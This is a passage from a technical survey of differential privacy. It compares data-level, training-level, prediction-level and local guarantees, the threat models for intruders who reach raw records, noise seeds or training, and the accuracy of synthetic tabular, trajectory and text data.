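For some tasks, no amount of data would let the operator replace a private interface with an equally accurate private model. Dwork and Feldman's example is learning a cut-off, such as the income above which people repay their loans. Under pure DP, the number of examples a private learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible cut-offs, so no finite dataset is enough when there are infinitely many.

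The number of examples their interface needs does not depend on how many cut-offs are possible. To answer a question about an income x, it starts with a probability of 1/2 of saying "yes". It goes through the examples with incomes below x in increasing order, raising the probability by a factor of roughly e^ε for each "yes" label and lowering it by the same factor for each "no", while keeping it between α and 1 − α. It then answers "yes" with the resulting probability. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.05, their formula requires 1,771 examples and guarantees an average error of at most 8.2% if some cut-off fits the data perfectly. The ε of 0.5 covers only one answer, and a second answer adds another 0.5.

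### When the model's guarantee protects people better

The ranking seems to give absurd results in some cases. Suppose one company randomises every word of its customers' messages at ε = 10 per word and trains an ordinary model on the result, while another trains on the raw messages with user-level DP at ε = 1. The first company has the data-level guarantee, but its customers have much less protection against someone who studies the finished model. Its guarantee allows an attacker who starts out 50% sure of a single word to become 99.995% sure. At the second company, leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a customer's messages were used can become at most 73% sure.

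The objection is correct, but it doesn't contradict the ranking, which compares guarantees with the same ε, δ and privacy unit. The two companies' guarantees differ in both ε and unit, so comparing them requires converting the per-word guarantee into a per-customer one. For pure DP, this multiplies the per-word ε of 10 by the number of words, so a customer who wrote 200 words has a limit of ε = 2,000. To match the other company's ε = 1 for that customer, the first company would have to randomise each word at ε = 0.005.

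The conversion weakens the guarantee even more when δ is above zero. If an example-level guarantee is (ε, δ)-DP and a user contributed up to k examples, the user-level guarantee is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-DP. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues give an example with 20 examples per user, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. That δ is far smaller than usual, yet the user-level guarantee has ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. With a more usual δ of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a user-level δ in the trillions, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues warn that such conversions can be loose and that guarantees for different units are generally not comparable.

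The unit also determines which parts of a record the guarantee covers. The noised dataset from the drug survey has only label DP, so anyone who reads it sees each person's true age, region and occupation. If the agency had collected true answers and trained a model with DP-SGD at ε = ln 3 per respondent, the model's guarantee would have covered those three fields as well as the drug answer. DP-SGD is therefore better for a respondent who worries mainly that the published model will reveal their occupation, but the coin better protects the drug answer if someone steals the agency's files.

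So when the guarantees don't match, neither is necessarily stronger overall. In the two-company example, user-level training at ε = 1 does not protect the stored messages, and randomising each word at ε = 10 protects them very little.

### Releasing data and learning from it

Learning theorists have studied the same asymmetry by comparing private learners with sanitizers. A private learner is a DP algorithm that takes labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. A sanitizer is a DP mechanism that turns a dataset into a new one that gives nearly the same answers to a fixed class of questions of the form "what share of the rows satisfies this condition?"

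*Private Learning and Sanitization* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) proves that a sanitizer can be used to build a private learner. The learner sanitizes the examples, then outputs the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the sanitized dataset. Choosing the rule never uses the raw data, so ε stays the same.

To see why the learner's rule is accurate, suppose sanitizing changes every rule's error rate by at most 2 percentage points, and error rates in the raw sample are within 1 point of those in the population. The correct rule makes no errors on the raw sample, so its error rate on the sanitized sample is at most 2%. The learner picks a rule that does at least as well on the sanitized sample, so that rule's error rate is at most 4% on the raw sample and 5% in the population.

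This argument needs a dataset that preserves error rates, which depend on the labels as well as the features. Beimel and colleagues show how to build one from a sanitizer that handles only the features. They split the raw data by label, sanitize each half separately and include a noisy count of the records in each half. The total privacy parameter rises to 6ε because this procedure runs several mechanisms on the raw data.

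Under pure DP, a dataset large enough to train a private model can be too small to produce a useful private dataset. Suppose each record is a string of d bits, and each rule in the class labels exactly one string positive. Beimel and colleagues report that a private learner can learn this class from a fixed number of examples, however large d is, if it may output rules from outside the class. A sanitizer, which releases a private version of the data, needs a number of rows proportional to d.

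Their proof uses a family of datasets with m rows each, in which a share 3α of the rows holds one particular d-bit string and the rest hold a common filler string, where α is the error allowed in each answer. No sanitized dataset can be accurate for two members, because the true frequency of one of the strings differs between them by 3α. Any two members differ in 3αm rows, so DP requires that a sanitizer given one of them produce an output accurate for another with probability at least e^(−3εαm) times its success rate on that other dataset. Each such output is a failure, and with about 2^d members the probabilities add up, so m has to grow with d to keep the total small. With ε = 1, α = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, m must be at least about 77 for strings of 30 bits and about 700 for strings of 300 bits.

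This bound doesn't apply to the learner because the learner doesn't have to reveal which string is the right one. Its rules accept an enormous number of strings, most of which never occur in the data. A sanitized dataset has to show which strings are common.

Allowing a small δ makes the two tasks much more alike. Bousquet, Livni and Moran (2019), in *Synthetic Data Generators*, prove that any class with a private learner then also has a private synthetic data generator, provided the learner always outputs a rule from the class and copes with data that no rule in the class fits perfectly. In their proof, a generator proposes a synthetic distribution, and a discriminator looks for a question whose answer differs noticeably between that distribution and the real data. The generator corrects its proposal until no such question remains. The private learner plays the discriminator, so the generator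 sees the real data only through DP answers, and the final distribution inherits their combined guarantee.

The procedure requires the holder of the raw data to run the learner on it over many rounds, and the privacy loss adds up. Bousquet and colleagues also say that it is computationally inefficient, however fast the learner is. A contractor who has only a DP model can sample from it or use it to label public records, but cannot use this theorem to produce a DP version of the dataset behind it.

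Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* that a sanitizer exists for a class exactly when the class's Littlestone dimension is finite, which settled a question that Bousquet and colleagues had left open. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may have to make when it labels examples one at a time and is told after each whether it was right. The same condition decides whether a private learner exists.

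A private learner and a sanitizer can still need very different amounts of data. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, Ghazi and colleagues give a private learner whose sample size grows roughly as d⁶. Their upper bound for a sanitizer grows as a double exponential, 2 to the power of a multiple of 2^d. The best lower bound hardly grows with d, so a sanitizer could need far less data than the upper bound. For cut-offs with infinitely many possible values, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, so neither a sanitizer nor a private learner exists, even with δ above zero, though Dwork and Feldman's interface can still answer a question about them.

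## What an intruder on the input side learns

The guarantees compared so far limit what people can learn from a mechanism's output. An intruder may instead reach the input side, meaning the raw records, their storage and the steps that prepare them for the mechanism. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to reduce the personal data used in machine learning, orders adversaries by how early they gain access. A defence against an untrusted collector often also works against later adversaries, but a defence against someone who sees only the finished model assumes that every earlier party is trustworthy.

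### Someone reads the raw records

If the agency used a central mechanism, a thief who copies its completed questionnaires learns everything in them, whatever the value of ε, because the guarantee covers only what the mechanism releases. NIST's blog post *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* treats security and privacy as separate problems. Security controls who can access data, and privacy controls what people can infer from a release.

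If an agency publishes a DP dataset and someone steals the original questionnaires, the agency's privacy claim is still true, but it doesn't cover what the thief learns from them. The raw records may also exist in backups, the cleaned table and error logs, and a thief needs only one of these.

Only local noise protects respondents from this intruder. People who hear only that an organisation uses DP can't tell whether it adds noise locally. *Models Matter*, a study of how to describe local and central DP to the public, finds that existing explanations fail to set accurate expectations. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) recommends that public entries about DP systems name the privacy model, such as local or central, and that fuller entries also list the parties involved, what each is trusted to do, and why.

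None of these guarantees protects people whose data is used only for a prediction. Staab and colleagues consider adversaries who intercept that data. In their running example, a hospital sends patients' measurements to a cloud provider and gets back a disease-risk score. A new patient's measurements were never in the training data, so a guarantee for the training data doesn't cover them.

### Someone reads the training dataset

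If the contractor loses a laptop that holds the DP dataset, the finder learns no more than the agency's ε allows. The agency accepted that risk when it handed over the file.

The agency should give every contractor the same noised file. If it tosses fresh coins for each of three contractors, a thief who steals all three files and finds three "yes" reports on the same person can raise a 50% suspicion to 96%. If the three files are identical, the suspicion rises only to 75%.

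With training-level or prediction-level protection, the training dataset is a tidier form of the raw data, and an intruder who reads it learns everything in it. The owner can limit the damage by collecting less. Staab and colleagues distinguish between removing records, removing or coarsening attributes (for example, storing age ranges instead of ages) and perturbing values. Removing records lowers the risk for the population as a whole but leaves the remaining people just as exposed. None of these steps gives an ε unless the owner adds noise in a way that satisfies differential privacy.

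### Someone watches the training

DP-SGD's guarantee covers the noised sums of gradients and the checkpoints computed from them. It doesn't cover each row's gradient, the clipped gradients or their exact sum, which the software computes before it adds the noise.

A single gradient can reveal a whole row. Suppose the agency trains a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. For one row, training changes each weight in proportion to (y − p) times the feature, where y is the true label and p is the predicted probability, and changes the constant in proportion to y − p. If a 34-year-old answered "yes" (y = 1) and the model predicts p = 0.3, the age weight's entry is 0.7 × 34 = 23.8 and the constant's entry is 0.7. Dividing the first by the second gives the age, 34, and the other features follow in the same way. The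 constant's entry is positive, so the answer was "yes".

Clipping doesn't hide the ratio. If the row has two other features, each equal to 1, clipping the gradient to length 1 shrinks these entries to about 0.9987 and 0.02937, and their ratio is still 34. The sum of the clipped gradients is not safe either, because an intruder who knows every other row in the batch can compute those rows' clipped gradients from the current model and subtract them.

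An intruder who watches the input side can also learn which rows the software used in each step. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes this stays secret. If a step would be ε-DP for the rows in its batch, and the software includes each row at random with probability q, the step satisfies DP with the smaller parameter ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) for neighbouring datasets that differ by adding or removing a row. With ε = 1 and q = 1%, that is about 0.017. Against an intruder who sees the list of rows, the step's guarantee for each row on it is only ε = 1.

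If the contractor trains on a differentially private dataset, an intruder can watch the whole training process without weakening the guarantee, because every gradient is computed from noised rows. Under prediction-level protection, the training itself is ordinary, so no guarantee covers what the intruder sees.

### Someone learns the noise

An intruder who knows the noise can subtract it. If the agency publishes a count of 412.7 and the intruder learns that the noise was 12.7, the true count is 400. Anyone who also knows the answers of all but one respondent can then work out the last answer for certain. In DP-SGD, the seed determines the noise for every step, so someone with the seed and the checkpoints can recover the sum of clipped gradients at each step.

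An attacker can guess a short seed even if it never leaks. Many programs accept a 32-bit seed, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all within hours. Suppose the agency generates all its coin tosses from such a seed, and an attacker who has the published dataset already knows the true answers of 60 respondents. For each candidate seed, the attacker simulates those 60 reports and compares them with the published ones. A wrong seed matches any one report with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8, so it matches all 60 about once in 1.8 trillion tries. A seed that matches all 60 is therefore almost certainly the real one. The attacker can then use it to work out whose first coin landed heads, and so who certainly reported the truth.

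This attack works because the software can produce only 4.3 billion sequences of coin tosses, while the proof that the tosses satisfy ε = ln 3 assumes truly random coins. The attack therefore doesn't contradict DP's guarantee, which sets no limit on an attacker's computing power. A cryptographic random-number generator with a long secret seed makes the search impractical, but the guarantee then depends on the strength of that generator.

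Reusing a seed can be dangerous even if the seed stays secret. Suppose the agency publishes 412.7, one respondent then withdraws, and staff rerun the script with the same seed. The noise is the same, so the new figure is 411.7 if that person answered "yes" and still 412.7 if they answered "no". With fresh noise, the two releases together would have twice the original ε, and the difference between them would be mostly noise.

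Fresh noise can weaken privacy when someone can repeat a release of the same data. Averaging 100 independent versions reduces the noise tenfold, and under zero-concentrated DP the total privacy loss ρ is 100 times as large as for one release. An operator could do this by repeatedly crashing and restarting a training program. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google prevents this in a system that trains models on data from people's phones. In the paper's example, a program publishes a checkpoint every ten rounds and saves encrypted recovery data after every round. If it fails in round 206, it may restart only from the data saved after rounds 200 to 205, so it can't publish an earlier checkpoint again with new noise.

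### Someone adds records

An attacker may be able to poison the dataset by adding records to it, for example by filling in the survey many times under invented names. The definition of DP covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that contain the attacker's records. The inserted rows are the same in D and D′, and only the target's row differs, so the ε for that row doesn't change.

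However, poisoning can raise the actual leakage towards the limit. In the earlier example, the agency releases only the majority answer, flipped with probability 1/4, so ε = ln 3. If 600 people other than the target answered "no" and 400 answered "yes", the target's answer can't change the majority, and the release reveals nothing about that answer. An attacker who knows these totals can add 200 "yes" forms to make a tie, so that the target's answer decides the majority. The release can then raise the attacker's suspicion about that answer from 50% to 75%. Without the flip, the attacker would learn the answer for certain.

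Models trained without differential privacy have no such guaranteed limit. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data made inference attacks on other people's records 10 to 100 times more successful. A model that leaks little in tests on clean data may therefore leak much more when strangers can contribute to its training set, so a proven worst-case ε is better evidence of privacy than a good result on those tests.

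The effect of poisoning depends on where the noise is added. When a service answers by noisy vote, inserted records can bring the vote close to a tie, where the one model trained on the target's record has the most influence. The operator must already set the noise for that case. In randomised response, inserted forms don't affect another person's report, so the dataset reveals no more about that person than before.

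Inserted participants do break a guarantee when the system relies on them to supply the noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes this risk in secure aggregation, a family of protocols that let a server learn the sum of many people's values but not the individual values. The server can send messages designed to maximise what the sum reveals about one person. Protecting these protocols against such a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, "continues to be a major challenge".

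### Deleting the raw data

If the agency destroys the questionnaires after it releases the DP dataset, a later thief finds only the dataset, which the guarantee covers. The total ε also stays fixed, because nobody can run another mechanism on the records. But the agency can no longer correct mistakes, check the dataset's accuracy against the originals, or answer questions that the dataset handles badly.

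Deletion has to include the backups, the cleaned tables, and the seed or record of the noise. It doesn't protect against anyone who read the records beforehand. An organisation with a DP-trained model can also delete its raw data, but it can't then retrain. Prediction-level protection allows less deletion, because the service must keep its unprotected models to answer questions.

Encryption makes deletion easier, since destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable. Google's system gives its decryption keys an expiry date. If phones upload data for six days under keys that last 30 days, 24 days remain for training. Daly and colleagues describe enforcement of this limit as "best-effort".

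Pan-privacy goes further by discarding each record as soon as it arrives and keeping only a private summary in memory. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) introduced the idea. For example, an agency that wants to know what share of a town's residents visited a drug clinic this year could store one bit for each resident, set at first by a fair coin toss. Whenever a resident visits, the software replaces their bit with a fresh one that is 1 with probability 3/4. Someone who copies the table sees a 1 with probability 3/4 for a resident who visited and 1/2 for one who didn't, and a 0 with probability 1/4 or 1/2. These probabilities differ by at most a factor of 2, so the table has ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however often a person visits.

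If a share t of the residents visited, the expected share of ones is 1/2 + t/4, and the agency solves for t. It also adds noise to the published figure, in case the intruder combines that figure with the stolen table. The table protects residents against only a single theft. A bit can change only when its owner visits, so an intruder who copies the table twice can be certain that anyone whose bit changed visited between the two copies. About half of the people who first visit in that period will have a changed bit.

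Residents must still trust the software that handles each visit and the staff who see them arrive. The method also works only for questions the agency chooses in advance, and it is rare in practice. According to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025), every system in the DP Deployments Registry, a public list of DP systems, uses the central or the local model.

### Controlling access

Organisations that must keep their raw data rely on ordinary security to protect it. The NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues arrange the parts of a DP claim in a pyramid, with the privacy parameters at the top and each layer depending on those below. *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary of the final text by the privacy vendor Captain Compliance, lists trust models, security and data collection among the layers. The guidelines call for strong security in the central model, with encryption and access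 controls on the raw data, because a breach can nullify the guarantee. A small ε on a badly secured dataset therefore fails the NIST evaluation, even if the mathematics is correct.

The earlier NIST blog post says the central model assumes that nobody can hack the server. A reader objected in a comment that this assumption defeats the purpose of threat modelling, which is to look for weaknesses in every component. The reply conceded that many such assumptions won't always hold in practice, and said the post stated them so that designers could judge whether they were reasonable.

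### Adding noise before the collector sees the data

OpenDP's *The Local Model* distinguishes a trusted curator, who applies DP correctly, from an adversarial one, who the analyst assumes will always try to breach privacy. Noise added on each person's device protects privacy with either curator, but people must still trust the device and its software. If the collector wrote the app, a user who can't inspect it has to trust the collector that it adds the noise. The collector may also learn things the noise doesn't hide, such as the address each report came from and when it arrived.

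NIST also describes the shuffle model, in which each person adds a little noise to their report and sends it to a shuffler. The shuffler passes reports on to the collector in batches. This requires less noise than the local model and more than the central one, but the guarantee depends on the shuffler not colluding with the collector.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide the individual values. In a common design, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. The first and second agree on 57, the first and third on 20, and the second and third on 88. They send 1 + 57 + 20 = 78, 0 − 57 + 88 = 31 and 1 − 20 − 88 = −107. The server adds these and gets 2, the correct total. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so that each message on its own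 looks random.

The exact total can still reveal one person's value to someone who knows the others, so each phone also adds a small share of the noise, an approach called distributed DP. With 10,000 phones, each contributes one ten-thousandth of the variance. If a third of them tell the server what they added, the noise the server doesn't know has only two thirds of the intended variance, and ρ is 1.5 times as large. Designers can allow for this by having every phone add more noise.

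A Sybil attack is far worse, because a server that controls 9,999 of the 10,000 phones can subtract everything except the target's value and the target's small share of the noise. This makes ρ 10,000 times its intended value, so a guarantee of 0.1 becomes 1,000. The blog "Ted is writing things" suggests asking whether any such protocol assumes that participants don't collude, and whether it relies on standard cryptographic assumptions or on hardware security.

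### Google's trusted hardware

Google's older system for training keyboard models combined secure aggregation with distributed DP. Phones computed gradients and uploaded them in protected form. A phone's owner could, with considerable effort, examine the software on the phone, but not what Google's servers did with the gradients.

In Daly and colleagues' new system, phones upload the training data itself, encrypted, and servers do nearly all the computing. The servers use trusted execution environments, protected areas that hide their memory from the server's operator and can prove which program they are running. Before uploading, a phone gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in such an environment, and checks that a public log has entries for the key service's software and for an access policy. The policy contains the complete training program and digital fingerprints of the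 software that will run it. The key service releases decryption keys only to software that matches the policy.

The operator can't read the uploads or the recovery data, and the software computes the gradients and adds the noise inside the protected environments. The operator can see released results, such as noised checkpoints, and which encrypted uploads each round uses. Google therefore doesn't claim the reduction in ε that secret random batches would allow. Daly and colleagues suggest two ways to hide which uploads are used: shuffling the data verifiably, or having the program fetch more uploads than it needs and secretly choose among them.

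The program limits how often it uses each phone's data and spaces those uses far apart, rather than relying on secret batches. For an English language model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round. Going through them all takes about 1,800 rounds, so no phone contributed more than three times in 5,000 rounds. In the older system, a phone could contribute up to eight times, with a gap of only 561 rounds. To reach the same ρ of 0.232, the older system would have needed nearly twice as much noise. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model trained in the new system with ρ = 0.215 did as well as the production model (ρ = 0.641) on the main usability measures. At δ = 10⁻⁶, these two ρ values correspond to ε ≈ 3.7 and 6.6.

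The hardware proves which program ran, but people still have to check that the program is private. The paper's sample program, which only demonstrates the interface, adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total and publishes the result. If one person can change the total by 1, one of the extreme results possible with that person's data is impossible without it. Each release therefore has a 1/21 chance, about 5%, of exposing that person outright, and its δ can't be lower than that under any method of privacy accounting. An auditor can find such a flaw by reading the program in the public log, but the log doesn't help if nobody reads it.

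Users also have to trust the chip makers, AMD and Intel. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current environments have known security limitations and that side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory use, may reveal information. Google had trained models of only up to 10 million parameters in such environments, about a hundredth of the size of VaultGemma. Its engineers are also combining trusted hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol, in a system for collecting statistics that Gascón and Raykova (2026) present in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*.

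### What each guarantee leaves standing

In the table, "ε holds" means the stated guarantee still limits what the intruder can learn about the fields it covers, and "no limit" means it doesn't. The data-level column is for a dataset that was made by a central mechanism and whose owner kept the raw data. The local column is for a model trained on reports to which each person added their own noise.

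| Intruder | Data-level | Training-level (DP-SGD) | Prediction-level | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the raw store | No limit, unless the owner has deleted the raw data | No limit, unless the owner has deleted the raw data | No limit | ε holds, because the store contains only noised reports |
| Reads the training dataset | ε holds | No limit | No limit | ε holds |
| Watches the model's training | ε holds for every step | ε holds for noised sums and checkpoints if the batches stay secret; no limit for per-row gradients | No limit | ε holds for every step |
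| Learns the noise or its seed | Guarantee fails | Guarantee fails | Guarantee fails for the answers affected | Guarantee fails for the people whose noise leaked |
| Inserts records | ε holds, but leakage may rise towards it | ε holds, but leakage may rise towards it | ε holds for each answer, but leakage may rise towards it | ε holds, and other people's reports leak no more than before |

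## Choosing where to add the noise, and what each choice costs

A data-level guarantee holds against more intruders than a training-level one, but it usually reduces accuracy more. DP-SGD only has to hide each respondent in the gradients of one model, whereas a DP dataset has to hide them in every later use. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues add that people expect such a dataset to be useful for purposes its makers didn't foresee, so a good one is generally harder to produce than a good model for one task.

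### One number from 10,000 people

Suppose the agency surveys 10,000 people and wants only the share who used drugs, at ε = ln 3. With the coin tosses, each report has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, whatever the true answer. To estimate the true share, the agency doubles the share of "yes" reports and subtracts 1/2. The doubling also doubles the error, so the standard error of the estimate is 2 × √(3/16 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0087, or 0.87 percentage points.

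In the central model, changing one person's answer moves the share by at most 1/10,000. Dividing that by ε gives the scale of the Laplace noise, about 0.000091. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or 0.00013, about 67 times smaller than the error from the coins. The coins' error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, while the Laplace error shrinks with the number itself, so the ratio between them grows with the size of the survey. To match the Laplace release with coins, the agency would need about 45 million respondents.

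The factor of 67 overstates the practical loss of accuracy if the 10,000 people are a sample from a larger population. For a true share of 30%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.0046. The total standard error is then 0.0098 with the coins and 0.0046 with Laplace noise, which is a difference of roughly a factor of two.

The comparison is also between local and central noise, which is a separate choice from protecting the data or the training. A trusted agency can turn its noisy count into a dataset by writing that many "yes" rows and filling the rest with "no". This one-column DP dataset is as accurate as the count, apart from rounding. Releasing a dataset adds further error when it has many columns.

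### Fifty questions instead of one

Suppose the questionnaire has 50 yes/no questions and the agency doesn't know which models people will want to train. The dataset should then preserve at least the two-way marginals, which record how often each combination of answers occurs for each pair of columns. Fifty columns form 1,225 pairs. Even with just one count per pair, the number of people who said "yes" to both questions, one respondent can change all 1,225 counts by 1.

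With Gaussian noise and Bun and Steinke's conversion rule, ε = ln 3 at δ = 10⁻⁶ allows a ρ of about 0.021, so each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 171 people. If the agency wanted one model that depended on only ten of those counts, such as drug use paired with each of ten features, a standard deviation of 15 would be enough. The noise for the dataset is 11 times as large because it also protects 1,215 counts that the model never uses.

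Local noise is much less accurate. If each respondent randomises all 50 answers and splits ε equally among them, the standard error for each question's share is about 0.46, which is too large to be useful for a number between 0 and 1. The agency could instead ask each person one question, chosen at random, and use the whole ε on it. That reduces the error to about 0.07 for a share of 30%, but each row then holds only one answer, so a model trained on the rows can't learn how answers to different questions are related.

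### The difficulty of writing the rows

Noisy counts are easy to release, but turning them into rows can be computationally hard. In *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, Ullman and Vadhan (2020) show that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time DP algorithm can take a table with d yes/no columns and produce synthetic rows that keep all two-way marginals within a certain fixed error for every such table. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. There are at most (2d)² two-way marginals, or 10,000 for 50 columns, and an ordinary computer can add noise to them almost instantly.

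The proof constructs a table in which each row encodes a message together with a valid digital signature. The encoding breaks the question "is this signature valid?" into many small checks that each read only a few columns. Every original row passes all the checks, and this shows in the marginals. Synthetic rows with accurate marginals must therefore pass most of the checks too, and anyone can then decode a validly signed message from one of them. Either that message was in the original table and the generator has leaked a row, or it is new and the generator has forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. Releasing noisy marginals avoids the problem because it doesn't require producing any rows that pass the checks.

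This result concerns worst-case tables of encoded signatures, which survey answers don't resemble. Exhaustive methods also work for tables with few columns. Ullman and Vadhan describe an earlier algorithm whose running time grows as 2^d for d columns, which is feasible for ten columns but not for fifty, where 2^50 is about 10^15. Practical generators therefore guarantee privacy, but not accuracy, for every table.

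### What marginal-based generators achieve

Most successful generators for tables fit a probability distribution to noisy marginals and sample rows from it. Their accuracy depends heavily on which marginals they measure. AIM, one of the leading methods, works in rounds. In each round it makes a differentially private random choice of a marginal that the current distribution fits badly, measures that marginal with Gaussian noise and refits the distribution. It continues until the privacy budget runs out. If the last measurement barely changed the distribution, AIM uses more of the budget on the next one.

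AIM favours the statistics that the analyst says matter. A simpler method, MST, privately works out which pairs of columns are most strongly related, then measures a set of pairs that links all the columns in a tree. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee to preserve relationships it didn't measure. An analyst who names the likely uses in advance therefore recovers some accuracy for those uses but risks poor results for others.

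Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models*, work out how errors in the marginals affect a model. They consider linear models, such as logistic regression, and synthetic data that roughly preserves the marginals of every set of up to d columns. A polynomial of degree d − 1 can approximate the model's loss on a row, meaning the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. When multiplied out, each term of the polynomial involves at most d columns, so its average over the table depends only on the marginal of those columns. If the marginals nearly agree, every linear model has nearly the same average loss on both tables, and the best model for the synthetic table is close to the best for the real one. For logistic regression, the extra loss is at most of the order of

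1/(d − 1) + (3m)^(d−1) · ν/n,

where m is the number of features, n is the number of rows and ν is the largest total error in any marginal. The first term comes from the polynomial approximation and remains however large the table is. The second fades as n grows.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for some distributions, any generator that works only from noisy marginals must have an error of at least order 1/(ln n)³. Established methods for training such models directly under DP have errors of order 1/n or less. When n grows from 10,000 to a million, 1/n falls by a factor of 100 and 1/(ln n)³ by a factor of 3.4. In theory, direct training is therefore clearly better on large datasets.

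Their experimental results look much more favorable to synthetic data. They used AIM to generate synthetic data from six public datasets, trained logistic regressions on it and tested the models on real records.

| Dataset | Rows | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 2 | Trained on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 60,420 | 81.2% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
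| Law | 20,798 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Compas | 7,214 | 58.7% | 65.8% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Churn | 3,859 | 71.9% | 74.8% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Heart | 303 | 57.2% | 71.9% | 78.0% | 80.2% |

No one could have predicted these results from the upper bound. For the Adult data, with 14 features and d = 4, the factor (3m)^(d−1) is about 74,000, which is more than the number of rows. The bound therefore allows a very large loss, while the experiment found a loss of 0.3 points at ε = 1. The lower bound applies only to specially constructed distributions.

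Zhou and colleagues also trained models directly on the real records with DP-SGD at ε = 1. DP-SGD did worse than AIM on the Heart and Dutch datasets, though they think more tuning could improve it. So for modest-sized tables and simple models, training on a DP dataset can match or beat direct DP training.

Average accuracy can hide larger losses for some groups. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on synthetic data that AIM and MST generated from four datasets, with ε from 0.05 to 20. These classifiers were generally less accurate than those trained on the original data, and the gaps between groups, such as men and women, could widen. The same amount of noise affects small groups more. For example, noise of 171 people is about 2% of a group of 8,000 but 57% of a group of 300.

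Angelozzi and Arcolezi then applied standard fairness corrections to AIM data and compared nearly 21,000 pairs of results with and without the corrections. On average, the corrections narrowed the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions by 8.8 percentage points and the gap in correctly identified positives by 11.9 points, but widened the gap in overall accuracy by 2.0 points. Corrections that adjusted the finished model's predictions worked best.

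With MST, accuracy stayed well below its non-private level even at large ε, probably because reducing the noise can't restore relationships that MST never measured. The benchmark doesn't include DP-SGD, so it doesn't show which approach is fairer. Earlier work that Angelozzi and Arcolezi cite found that DP-SGD also harms minority groups disproportionately.

### Routes through a city

Location data has far more possible values than a survey table, so researchers usually use neural generators. Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, trained three kinds of generator with DP-SGD at ε = 10, counting each GPS route as one record. They compared 3,000 synthetic routes with 3,000 real ones, mainly by measuring how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other.

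On 1.56 million taxi routes from Porto, DP-SGD roughly doubled this distance for two of the generators when they also received details of real routes, such as average speed. The distance rose eightfold for one generator without such details. The synthetic points kept the overall shape of the city but blurred its road network, so the data might be useful only for a rough density map. On GeoLife, which has 69,504 routes, the results were largely unusable. Most of the DP-trained generators still beat a leading DP method without neural networks on the Porto data, which suggests that the task itself is as much of a problem as DP-SGD.

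Of the three models tested on Porto, a diffusion model, which generates routes by gradually removing random noise, gave the best results without DP. A GAN, in which one network generates routes and another is trained to tell them from real ones, gave the worst results without DP but the best with DP-SGD. The researchers suggest that the GAN may have benefited because they applied DP-SGD only to its generating network, which has about half as many parameters as the other models. A developer who chooses the model that performs best without DP may therefore choose the wrong one for training with DP.

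### Text

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues consider fine-tuning a language model with DP the best way to get high-quality synthetic text, provided the data owner has enough records and computing power. They suggest having at least tens of thousands of privacy units. The owner can then train a second model on the synthetic documents. The alternative is to fine-tune the second model directly on the original documents with DP.

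*ContinuousBench* (2026) compares the two routes by testing whether models can answer questions about facts in the original texts. In the synthetic route, the generator may not learn a fact, or the fact may get lost when the generator writes new documents and another model trains on them. Direct DP fine-tuning avoids the second problem because it doesn't use synthetic documents. It did better in some settings but remained far below non-private training. On a news collection, its accuracy was substantially higher for facts that were repeated more often. This is expected, because DP limits the influence of any one record and a repeated fact appears in many.

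Direct fine-tuning with DP also lowers task scores considerably. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, the score fell from 0.926 without DP to 0.871 at ε = 3. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 0.872 to 0.789. Weakening the guarantee to ε = 8 raised the scores only to 0.874 and 0.796, so most of the loss came with the switch to DP training.

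A larger generator doesn't necessarily produce more useful data under DP. *SynBench* (2025) compares generators with one, three and eight billion parameters. Larger models generally did better without DP, but this pattern didn't hold under DP, and on one dataset the smallest model was the best at every ε up to 4. The benchmark also estimates whether each dataset had leaked into the models' original training data. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters beat fine-tuning the whole model on datasets with no detected leak, but full fine-tuning mostly did better on the others, perhaps because it revived memorised text. Good scores for DP text on a well-known public dataset may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same method would work on a company's unseen documents.

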